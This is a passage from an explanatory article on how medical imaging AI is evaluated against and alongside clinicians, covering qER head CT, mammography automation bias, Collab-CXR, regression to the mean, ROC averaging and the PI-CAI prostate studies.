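| 65% (the study) | 46 | 19 |

A prevalence of 10% is a reasonable assumption for an emergency department. *Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department* (Parillo, Calabrese and colleagues, 2025) found acute disease on 228 of 2,908 consecutive scans, or 8%. The share would be higher under AI-REACT's definition, which also counts old infarcts.

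By the same calculation, emergency doctors with qER would find 88 of the abnormal scans among these 1,000 patients and raise about 223 false alarms, while radiologists without it would find 89 and raise about 85.

### One hospital and the missing scans

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the study, which is doubtful. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined qER's output in routine use on a random sample of 1,315 urgent scans from 44 British hospitals, and 8.5% of the scans showed bleeding. The software raised a false alarm for bleeding on 5.7% of the scans without any, compared with 19% in AI-REACT. One reason may be that 27 of the 79 scans without bleeding in AI-REACT showed another critical abnormality, whereas most of those in the audit were probably unremarkable. The auditors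 also saw the software's result before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If the software raises fewer false alarms in routine use, its users probably will too, and the estimate of 50 more false alarms per 1,000 patients would be too high.

The exclusions have the opposite effect. Novak and colleagues left out patients who had had brain surgery, and scans with metal or other significant artefacts, because both are known to make qER unreliable. In the audit, patients moving during the scan caused 21 of the software's 69 false alarms, more than any other problem. Confused or injured patients often cannot keep still, but emergency departments have to scan them anyway. The results therefore apply to patients whose scans the software can handle, and a hospital would need a way to identify the others.

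Only the readers came from several trusts, as in FRACT-AI, although Novak and colleagues call the study a multicentre validation of the software. They also argue that the small benefit for radiologists should temper expectations, and that using consecutive cases brings their data closer to routine practice. But the cases were consecutive only within quotas, and abnormal scans were about eight times as common in the set as in the Italian hospital.

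The paper acknowledges the enrichment and other limitations. Readers had the text of the request form but could not examine the patient, which puts emergency doctors at a disadvantage because they normally know how badly hurt someone is. Readers also worked without the distraction and fatigue of a real shift, and the set may have contained few difficult scans, so the AI could have had less to improve. Novak and colleagues want prospective studies before hospitals let emergency doctors act on these scans without waiting for a report.

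### Discrepancies in the record

The published abstract does not report the primary outcome. It gives the changes in sensitivity and specificity, then states that "reader confidence did not change significantly", although neither the paper's results section nor the supplement compares readers' confidence. In the abstract of the AI-REACT preprint, the same sentence has "Reader confidence AUC". It probably referred to the primary outcome, the AUC calculated from confidence ratings, before someone removed "AUC". A clinician who reads only the published abstract would not learn that the main comparison was non-significant.

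Several other details differ from one document to another:

| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| P-value for the primary outcome | 0.076 in the paper, 0.13 in the supplement |
| Aided sensitivity | 89.7% in the abstract, 89.8% in the results |
| Emergency doctors | 10 in the results, 15 in the abstract and methods |
| qER's highest AUC | 0.976 in the abstract, 0.986 in the results |
| Midline shift with AI | Sensitivity fell according to the discussion, rose according to the supplement |
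| Washout | Two weeks in the protocol and paper, four in the registry |

Most of these are probably slips, and none changes the main findings. Only the p-value of 0.13 fits the published confidence interval. The abstract also omits qER's AUC of 0.604 for mass effect from its range, which starts at 0.821.

The sources also differ on the primary outcome, which is more serious. The protocol and the paper name only the AUC, but the registry entry, ISRCTN's *The impact of an AI tool on diagnostic accuracy* (2023), lists sensitivity, specificity, both predictive values, the AUC and reading time as primary outcomes. Under the registry's list, the rise in sensitivity would count as a success. The entry dates from October 2023, about two months after the last reader enrolled. The protocol is the better guide because it commits the team to a single measure and the journal received it in September 2023,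 six months before the planned end of data collection and analysis.

Some planned analyses are missing from the paper and its supplement. Fu and colleagues planned to report qER's stand-alone accuracy for any critical abnormality, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the readers on the primary outcome. They also planned to break the results down by how difficult the neuroradiologists found each scan, and to compare how often readers agreed with the software when it was right and when it was wrong. That last analysis would have tested Novak and colleagues' explanation that readers failed to dismiss false marks.

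## How readers respond to correct and incorrect AI output

An AI tool can correct some of a reader's mistakes and cause others, and the average gain shows only the difference. To see both, researchers sort the readings by whether the AI was right and whether the reader was right without it and with it. In this invented study, ten readers each interpret 100 cases under both conditions, and the AI is right on 85 of the cases:

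| Reader unaided | Reader aided | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 690 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 100 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 35 |
| Total | | 850 | 150 |

The 100 readings in the second row are *corrected errors*, where the reader was wrong alone but right after seeing the AI's correct output. The 80 in the third row are *AI-induced errors*, where the reader was right alone but wrong after seeing the AI's incorrect output. Although both numbers are large, accuracy rises only from 81.0% to 82.5%. From those two averages alone, someone might think the readers had mostly ignored the software.

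On the cases that the AI gets right, the readers' accuracy rises from 82% to 93%. On the cases it gets wrong, their accuracy falls from 73% to 23%. The average gain therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, even if readers always respond to it in the same way:

| AI wrong on | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 4.5 points |
| 15% of cases | 1.5 points |
| 20% of cases | −1.5 points |

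A hospital whose scanners cause the software a few more mistakes could lose accuracy with a tool that helped in the study.

A rate of AI-induced errors also needs a clear denominator. In the example, the rate is 8% of all readings, but 73% of the readings in which the AI was wrong and the reader was right without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, reports a rate of about 7%, or 38 of 560 AI-supported estimates. But the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, while 29 did the reverse.

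Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report a much better balance between errors corrected and errors introduced. Eight pathologists each read 658 cases with and without AI, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The answer was wrong without AI and right with it in 477 pairs, and the reverse in 32. But the AI was wrong in only 120 pairs, equivalent to about 15 cases, so the study provides little evidence on how pathologists handle the AI's mistakes.

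Only 12 of the 32 answers that changed from correct to incorrect with AI met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The other 20 may reflect ordinary inconsistency, since readers who see a case twice change some of their answers even without AI. This inconsistency must also account for some of the apparent corrections. Researchers could estimate its effect by having some readers interpret the cases twice without AI.

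### A mammography study rich in AI mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, overlooking problems that a system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. In breast screening, a reader could miss a cancer that the software left unmarked, or recall a healthy woman because of a false mark.

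*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of how readers respond to correct and incorrect AI output, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. *Radiology* published the full paper in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial Lunit program that marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

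The team did not fake any of the software's output. They filled the set with its real mistakes, which made up 28 of the 60 cases:

| AI output | Cases | Median result, unaided to aided |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | Sensitivity 71% to 39% |
| Raised a false alarm | 14 | Specificity 21% to 39% |

The other cases were 26 cancers that the software marked correctly and six normal mammograms that it left unmarked.

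Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader found ten when reading alone but only five or six with the AI. Readers also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47, which is consistent with a less thorough search.

When the AI falsely flagged healthy women, readers cleared more of them with the AI than without it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

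Another explanation is that readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, whatever the software marked. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. The design cannot rule this out because every reader worked unaided first. Results for the 26 correctly marked cancers would help test this explanation, because a general reluctance to recall should have lowered sensitivity for them too, but the conference abstract by Taib and colleagues doesn't report them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study with a cancer-enriched set, found a similar pattern: sensitivity fell by 7% with AI and specificity rose by 28%.

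Less experienced readers may be easier to mislead with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 readings both with and without the AI.

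The mammography pilot shows that experienced readers can miss many cancers they would have found alone, but it is too small to estimate how often this happens. Each of the 14 missed cancers accounts for seven percentage points of a reader's sensitivity. The p-value for the fall in sensitivity was 0.002, the smallest that an exact signed-rank test on ten readers can give, so probably all ten did worse. But such a test treats the cases as fixed, and a different set of 14 missed cancers might give a different result. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists other limitations the researchers acknowledge: few normal cases without marks, a single vendor, and readers with little experience of AI.

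In practice, the software is wrong much less often than on this set. If it missed one cancer in ten, a 32-point fall in readers' sensitivity on those cancers would lower their overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. The software would then have to raise their sensitivity on the other cancers by about 3.6 points to offset that loss.

### Planted errors and real errors

Using a tool's real mistakes tests readers on the errors clinicians will face. However, the cases the software gets wrong may also be unusually hard for people, so researchers need an unaided reading of the same cases for comparison. Researchers who invent the AI's output can instead assign mistakes to cases at random, which separates the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. But invented mistakes may be more obvious, or more convincing, than real ones.

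In the best-known experiment with invented output, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that the readers believed the suggested scores came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

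| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare readings made with correct AI suggestions to readings made with incorrect ones. They include no unaided readings, so the table can't show how many errors the AI caused; readers might have made some of them anyway. The readers also had some reason to trust the system after ten correct suggestions in a row, and nobody told them that it would then be wrong 30% of the time.

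Incorrect AI output may lower readers' accuracy partly for reasons unrelated to automation. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written entirely by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it carried.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, did tell readers how accurate the output was. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules on 180 chest radiographs, first with boxes that supposedly came from an AI and at least two weeks later without them. The researchers had placed the boxes to give a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and quoted those figures to the readers. The table counts the answers that differed between the two sessions. It leaves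 out 12 radiographs on which the nodule had no box but something else did:

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boxes right (144 cases)** | | | |
| Right only with the boxes | 19 | 33 | 26 |
| Right only without them | 16 | 1 | 9 |
| **Boxes wrong (24 cases)** | | | |
| Right only with the boxes | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right only without them | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| **Net gain** | 3 | 21 | 17 |

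Radiologist 2 followed the boxes most closely. This reader had the largest net gain but also made 11 of the 15 AI-induced errors, even though they had been right without the boxes on only 15 of those 24 cases. Judging from the totals, this reader found eight nodules on the 12 omitted radiographs without the boxes and none with them. Radiologist 1 did worse with the boxes on 16 cases where the boxes were correct, so wrong advice cannot explain the decline. It could reflect inconsistency or the fixed order of the sessions.

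To judge how far to trust an unmarked image, readers need to know the prevalence as well as the AI's sensitivity and specificity. Two thirds of these radiographs showed a nodule, so even among the unmarked ones, one in five did. If 1% of patients had a nodule, only about one in 800 unmarked images would show one. A reader used to ordinary screening could therefore trust an unmarked image far too much in an enriched study.

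Software can also withhold output when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases where the AI was inaccurate. Clinicians were right 63% of the time without the AI, 53% with it, and 62% when it withheld low-confidence predictions. However, withholding predictions led clinicians to miss more diagnoses.

### Collab-CXR: three ways of pairing readers and cases

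The largest experiment on how radiologists use AI is Collab-CXR, in which 227 radiologists read chest radiographs from 324 patients at Stanford. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the public data. Radiologists read cases under four conditions: the radiograph alone, with clinical history, with AI, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a Stanford program that uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of 14 findings. The researchers used its real output and did not enrich the case set.

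No single design suited every question, so they used three:

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 159 | 33 | 35 |
| Cases per radiologist | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Pairing | Different cases under each condition | Every case under all four conditions | Every case without AI, then with it |
| Washout | Not needed | At least two weeks between sessions | None |
| Main weakness | No aided and unaided reading of the same case | Readers may remember cases | AI always comes with a second look |

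Design 1 can estimate the average effect of AI, but it cannot show which errors AI corrected or caused because no reader reads the same case twice. Designs 2 and 3 can identify these errors. In Design 2, the researchers also checked whether readers remembered the AI's output. Readers moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests that the two-week washout was long enough.

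In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), readers received figures on the software's accuracy, saw 50 example cases with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. They then used a slider to give the probability of each finding. The reference standard came from five chest radiologists at another hospital, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel. Each panel member gave their own probabilities, and a finding counted as present if the average exceeded 50%.

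On the two main groups of findings, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and outperformed 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's when they could see its output, but on average they came no closer to the panel. The AI helped them when it gave a finding a very low probability and made them worse when its probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average distance from the panel by 4%.

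Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how readers combine the two sources:

log odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds without AI

In this model, an ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts the AI's evidence only where it adds to their own. Automation bias means giving the AI too much weight relative to one's own judgement (b > d), and *automation neglect* means giving it too little (b < d). The radiologists showed automation neglect, but they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

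Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI then flags the same shadow. If the flag were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by four, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the flag adds no new information, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1. Readers can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still be misled when they count the same evidence twice.

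Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings. They measured each reader's error as the distance between the reader's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100, and grouped the results by how wrong the AI was:

| AI's distance from the panel | Reduction in readers' error with AI |
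|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 |

The first row covers 176,130 assessments and the last only 371, so the rare large harms barely affect the average. Readers did worse when the AI's probability was too high, but often improved when it was moderately too low. In the mammography pilot, by contrast, the harm came from cancers the AI missed. If radiologists tended to overestimate the probability of disease, an AI probability that was too low could have moved their estimates closer to the panel's. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from these results, because the cases the AI got wrong also differed from the others.

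Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, included all 227 radiologists and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Average accuracy was 90.1% unaided and 90.6% aided. Both figures are high partly because many of the 15 findings are rare, and readers easily answer correctly when a finding is absent.

### Do weaker readers benefit more?

Weaker readers have more mistakes to correct, so they might gain more from AI. In the lung pathology study, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points and senior ones 4.4. In the CT head study, sensitivity rose more among radiographers than among radiologists. These groups existed before anyone read a case. Ranking readers by their unaided scores in the study itself creates a problem called *regression to the mean*.

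Suppose that all readers have a true accuracy of 80% and the AI has no effect. Each reads 50 cases unaided and another 50, equally difficult, with the AI. Chance alone typically moves a score by about six points, so some readers will do unusually well or badly in the unaided reading. On average, though, they will all score 80% with the AI:

| Unaided score | Expected aided score | Apparent gain |
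|---|---|---|
| 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 86% | 80% | −6 points |

When readers are grouped by their unaided scores, AI can seem to help weak readers and harm strong ones even when all the readers are equally skilled and the AI has no effect. A reader who scores low by chance without AI is classed as weak, and the same low score makes that reader's gain with AI look larger.

Yu and colleagues show this algebraically. Let u* and a* be a reader's true error rates unaided and aided, and let e be the chance error in the measured unaided rate. If analysts use the same unaided readings for the baseline and the gain, the slope relating the gain to unaided error is

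[Cov(u* − a*, u*) + Var(e)] / [Var(u*) + Var(e)]

If the true gain is unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero, but Var(e) remains in the numerator. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points for true error rates and 5.7 points for chance variation. The slope is then 32/(16 + 32), or 0.67, when it should be zero.

The remedy is *split sampling*, which measures skill on some cases and the gain on others. For example, analysts can rank readers by their unaided answers to the odd-numbered cases and calculate each reader's gain on the even-numbered ones. A reader who was unlucky on the odd-numbered cases is no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky on the even-numbered ones, so Var(e) drops out of the numerator. To use the data more fully, Yu and colleagues calculated a reader's baseline for each unaided case from all of that reader's other unaided cases.

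Var(e) stays in the denominator, which makes real relationships look weaker. With the same variances, a true slope of 0.3 would come out as 0.1, so Yu and colleagues also corrected for this. Split sampling assumes that chance errors on different cases are unrelated, but a reader who was tired throughout the unaided session will do badly on both halves.

Without split sampling, Yu and colleagues found a slope of 0.36 (p < 0.001), which would have suggested that readers with ten more points of unaided error gain nearly four points more from AI. With split sampling, the slope was no longer significant. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not reliably predict the benefit either. Radiologists who did better unaided generally still did better with AI.

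Regression to the mean can also affect comparisons between cases. Agarwal and colleagues report that AI helped radiologists who were uncertain about a case and harmed those who were confident that a finding was absent. But they grouped the cases by the same unaided answers they used to measure the effect. Even without AI, a confident, correct answer can get much worse on a second reading but only slightly better. Their results grouped by the AI's confidence do not have this problem.

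Martin also kept the baseline and the gain separate, but added a second trait, *calibration*, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 91% is better calibrated than an equally accurate colleague whose average confidence is 98%. The table gives the change in the gain from AI, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation in each trait:

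| Analysis | Unaided accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration alone | | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both together | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | 0.49 (p = 0.026) |

Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues. Better calibration was also associated with larger gains among equally accurate radiologists, perhaps because they had a better sense of when to rely on the AI. The coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration. Because accurate radiologists tended to be well calibrated, the two relationships largely offset each other when Martin analysed each trait alone.

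Martin's result does not contradict that of Yu and colleagues, who used other measures of accuracy and left calibration out. Martin's result is also less certain than the p-values suggest, because the analysis was not preregistered, neither trait was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and calibration was not significant under two other definitions. The differences are also small. A radiologist one standard deviation less accurate than another, but equally well calibrated, would gain about seven more correct answers per 1,000.

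## Comparing the AI alone with clinicians

When researchers compare the AI alone with clinicians, readers no longer serve as their own controls, because the AI's score does not come from any reader in the sample.

### One algorithm against a sample of readers

Most imaging software gives the same output every time it processes the same scan, so it has no reader variance. The clinicians are still a sample from a larger group, and they read the same sample of cases that the software processes. The null hypothesis is that the software's true accuracy equals the average true accuracy of clinicians like those in the study.

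In the notation of the Obuchowski–Rockette model, with r readers,

Var(AI − readers' average) = (1/r)[σ²R + σ²ε + (r − 1)Cov2] + σ²A − 2CovA

Here σ²R is the variance of the readers' true unaided accuracy, σ²A is the variance of the AI's error from the sampling of cases, and CovA is the covariance between the AI's error and any one reader's.

Take ten readers and 200 cases, with σ²R = 0.0012, σ²ε = σ²A = 0.0010, Cov2 = 0.0005 and CovA = 0.0003. Suppose the AI's AUC is 0.05 higher than the readers' average:

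| Readers | Cases | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.033 | 1.5 |
| Fixed | Random | 0.031 | 1.6 |
| Random | Fixed | 0.013 | 3.8 |

The bottom row shows the result of an ordinary t-test that treats the AI's AUC as a known number and accounts only for variation among readers. This test makes a lead that could easily be due to chance look overwhelming. Doubling the number of cases would reduce the standard error in the top row to 0.024, while doubling the number of readers would reduce it only to 0.031.

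In 2013, Hupse and colleagues compared computer-aided detection (CAD) with radiologists using a method that treated the cases as fixed. *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists*, an online textbook chapter, extends the method to random cases. The analyst treats the software as an extra reader, subtracts its accuracy from each radiologist's, and tests whether the average difference is zero, allowing for variation among readers and cases. A later version of the chapter, *Standalone CAD*, suggests that the lack of an accepted method may be one reason researchers did not measure stand-alone performance.

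Some studies instead treat the readers as fixed. *FOCUS* (2026) compared an AI for diagnosing brain tissue during surgery with the mean of six readers. Its significance test randomly reversed the sign of the difference on individual cases, so the p-values apply only to those six readers.

### Better than the average reader

If readers' true AUCs average 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.035, an AI with an AUC of 0.91 is better than about 92% of them. In a very large study, even an advantage of 0.005 over the readers' average could be statistically significant, although such an AI would be better than only 56% of readers.

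According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists*, the mammography program Transpara had an AUC of 0.840 and the 101 radiologists averaged 0.814, but only 62 of them had a lower AUC than the AI. The ASCO Post adds that the AI was always less accurate than the best radiologist.

Comparing the AI with the best reader in a study is a little unfair to the AI, because the best of many readers partly owes that position to luck. Researchers who want to know whether an AI can match top specialists should choose the specialists by their results on other cases. The readers' average performance depends on who was recruited, so it is easier for an AI to match in a study with many trainees.

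### The averaging trap

Researchers often average the readers' sensitivities and specificities separately, then compare the resulting point with the AI's ROC curve. This can make an AI look better than equally skilled readers.

Suppose two readers and an AI all lie on the curve

sensitivity = (false-positive rate)^0.25

which has an AUC of 0.80. One reader rarely calls a case positive and the other does so readily:

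| | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reader | 5% | 47.3% |
| Less cautious reader | 40% | 79.5% |
| Average of the two | 22.5% | 63.4% |
| AI at the same false-positive rate | 22.5% | 68.9% |

The AI appears to be 5.5 percentage points more sensitive than the readers, although they all discriminate equally well in this example. The error arises because an ROC curve bends upwards, so the midpoint between two readers' points on it lies below the curve. The error grows with the difference between the readers' thresholds. If their false-positive rates were 20% and 25%, it would be only 0.1 percentage points.

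The average point describes what happens to patients who go to one of these two readers at random, and an AI with a 22.5% false-positive rate would find more of their cancers. But the readers could get the same improvement by agreeing on a threshold.

If readers rate their suspicion, analysts can avoid this problem by calculating each reader's AUC before averaging. In the example, the readers and the AI then both have an AUC of 0.80. The rating scale needs enough levels, though. If a reader answers only yes or no, at the 22.5% point on this curve, and the analyst joins the points with straight lines, the reader's AUC is 0.73, while an AI with continuous scores still gets 0.80.

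For yes-or-no answers, analysts can compare the AI with each reader at that reader's own false-positive rate, then average the differences. Here both differences are zero. Analysts can also use a *summary ROC curve*, which meta-analysts use to combine studies of a diagnostic test. It treats each reader as a separate study and needs only that reader's 2×2 table.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing AI with clinicians used simple averages. They fitted summary curves to several well-known studies:

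| Study | Readers | AI's AUC | Readers' summary AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer (Esteva and colleagues) | 22 | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Knee MRI (Bien and colleagues) | Not stated | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest radiographs (CheXNet) | 4 | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the dermatologists did better than the AI when compared using the summary curve, although the average dermatologist had appeared to do worse. The CheXNet study had only four readers, so the interval is too wide to support the paper's claim that the AI was significantly better than the average radiologist.

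These reanalyses are approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the values off published graphs by eye. A summary curve also extrapolates beyond the thresholds the readers actually used. It will be steeper than any individual reader's curve if the readers who call more cases positive are also more skilled.

The comparison also depends on the AI's threshold. In a test on 120 British screening examinations, 552 readers had an average sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 76%. At the developer's suggested threshold, the AI had a sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 89%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*. When researchers set the threshold to match the average reader, the figures were 91% and 77%, Radiology Business reports. A hospital would use a threshold chosen beforehand, so the results at the developer's threshold are a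 better guide to how the AI would perform there.

### Conditions that favour one side

Even with the right statistics, the two sides may not compete on equal terms:

| Condition | Who is at a disadvantage |
|---|---|
| No patient history, earlier images or advice from colleagues | Clinicians, who normally have them |
| Unfamiliar viewing software | Clinicians |
| A time limit | Clinicians |
| Test cases that were in the AI's training data | Clinicians, because the AI has already learned from the answers |
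| Extra images that the software cannot use | The AI |
| Scanners or patients unlike those in the training data | The AI |
| A reference standard that depends on the original radiologist's reading | The AI, if its opponent is that reading |

Withholding the history makes sense for comparing skill at interpreting images, but less sense for deciding whether software could replace a radiologist who would have had the history.

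### PI-CAI: the AI, the readers and the readers with the AI

The PI-CAI project on prostate MRI has tested AI alone, readers alone and readers with AI. Its software uses the scans and the patient's age, prostate volume and level of PSA (a blood marker) to detect clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer of intermediate or higher risk.

Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, compared it with 62 radiologists from 20 countries on 400 examinations. A year later, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, ran a crossover on 360 others. Each of 61 readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without the AI, four weeks apart. The AUCs were:

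| | AI alone | Readers aided | Readers unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 0.91 (0.87 to 0.94) | | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.89) |
| 2025 crossover | 0.947 (0.927 to 0.968) | 0.916 (0.893 to 0.938) | 0.882 (0.854 to 0.910) |

The AI was significantly better than the radiologists in the 2024 study. At the radiologists' average specificity of 57.7%, it found 6.8% more cancers, and at their average sensitivity of 89.4%, it raised 50.4% fewer false alarms. Averaging sensitivity and specificity across the 62 radiologists probably inflates both differences. The comparison of AUCs does not have this problem.

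In the crossover, using the AI raised readers' sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. AUC rose by 0.053 for non-experts and 0.018 for experts, and non-experts with the AI had a higher AUC than experts without it. Aided readers still performed worse than the AI alone, partly because they often kept their own false positives.

Twilt and colleagues planned significance tests only for aided against unaided reading. Based on the published intervals, the AI's lead of 0.031 over the aided readers is about two standard errors if the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. The AI and the readers assessed the same patients, so these errors are probably positively correlated, which would put the lead at more than two standard errors. However, the AI had an advantage because three of the four hospitals had also supplied its training data. Only 74 of the 360 examinations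 came from the fourth hospital.

Other prostate software may not help as much. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* tested a commercial product with six readers and 100 patients. The readers' AUC was 0.86 without it and 0.87 with it (p = 0.73).

#### The hospital's own readings

The 2024 study also compared the AI with the original hospital readings of 1,000 examinations. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI was no more specific than the hospital radiologists (68.9% against 69.0%). The abstract states that non-inferiority "was not confirmed", although the lower limit it gives for the difference, −0.04, is within the margin of −0.05.

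In UroToday's *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI*, Saha points out that hospital radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. The study readers had neither, though they had contrast-enhanced scans that the AI did not use. They also worked in an online viewer instead of at their own workstations, which Diagnostic Imaging (2024) notes as a limitation.

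Verification bias may also have helped the hospital radiologists, because their readings influenced who had a biopsy. At least three years of follow-up would have revealed some of the cancers they missed, but perhaps not all.

In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) plan a different test for their next study, partly because of this problem. In each of their three groups, between 33% and 67% of patients have no biopsy or follow-up to confirm a negative scan, so the team will test whether the AI is *interchangeable* with a radiologist. This means that it agrees with the diagnosis from routine care at least as often as a randomly chosen radiologist would, within a margin of 0.05. The test lets them include all 2,010 patients, but because it measures agreement rather than accuracy, a cancer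 that only the AI found would count as a disagreement.

#### Letting the AI decide some cases

Twilt and colleagues suggest that the AI could diagnose some patients by itself when it is highly confident. Whether this works depends on how accurate the AI and the radiologist each are and on which mistakes they share. Suppose each detects 90% of cancers, and the radiologist reads only the cases that the AI doesn't clear. Together they detect 90% of cancers if they miss the same ones, but only 81% if their misses are independent, because both must detect a cancer for it to be diagnosed.

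*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. When an AI rules patients out, the AI and radiologist together perform better if their scores correlate more strongly among diseased patients and less strongly among disease-free ones. The opposite holds when the AI rules patients in.

### Language models and other general-purpose systems

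Researchers now also test general-purpose systems that accept text and images and attempt many tasks. These studies compare clinicians with the combination of a model, its instructions and any tools it can use.

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, tested ClinGeX, which gives a language model 105 written procedures for interpreting genetic data. Forty-five professionals each assessed nine of 135 cases, three without AI, three with the chatbot DeepSeek and three with ClinGeX. The table shows how often an expert panel judged their conclusions substantially correct:

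| Task | No AI | With DeepSeek | With ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a genetic variant | 22.2% | 15.6% | 51.1% |
| Explaining a rare disease | 28.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% |
| Choosing the next step in cancer care | 31.1% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

ClinGeX significantly improved the results on all three tasks. Each percentage comes from only 45 assessments, so the apparent harm from DeepSeek on two tasks could be due to chance. In a separate test of the AI alone, ClinGeX itself ran on a DeepSeek model, which suggests the procedures and tools around a model can greatly affect its performance.

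In that separate test, ClinGeX agreed with the reference answer on an average of 71.7% of cases across three tasks, compared with 45.7% for the best rival system. This does not show that the AI alone outperforms its users, because the 223 cases came from public databases, not from the reader study, and the tasks and scoring were different.

Public cases may also have been in an AI's training data. Zheng and colleagues chose cases released after the rival systems' models were trained, and checked that no system had looked up the answers during the test. For the reader study, they reworded published case reports so that an AI could not easily find the originals.

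#### Five chatbots and three anaesthetists

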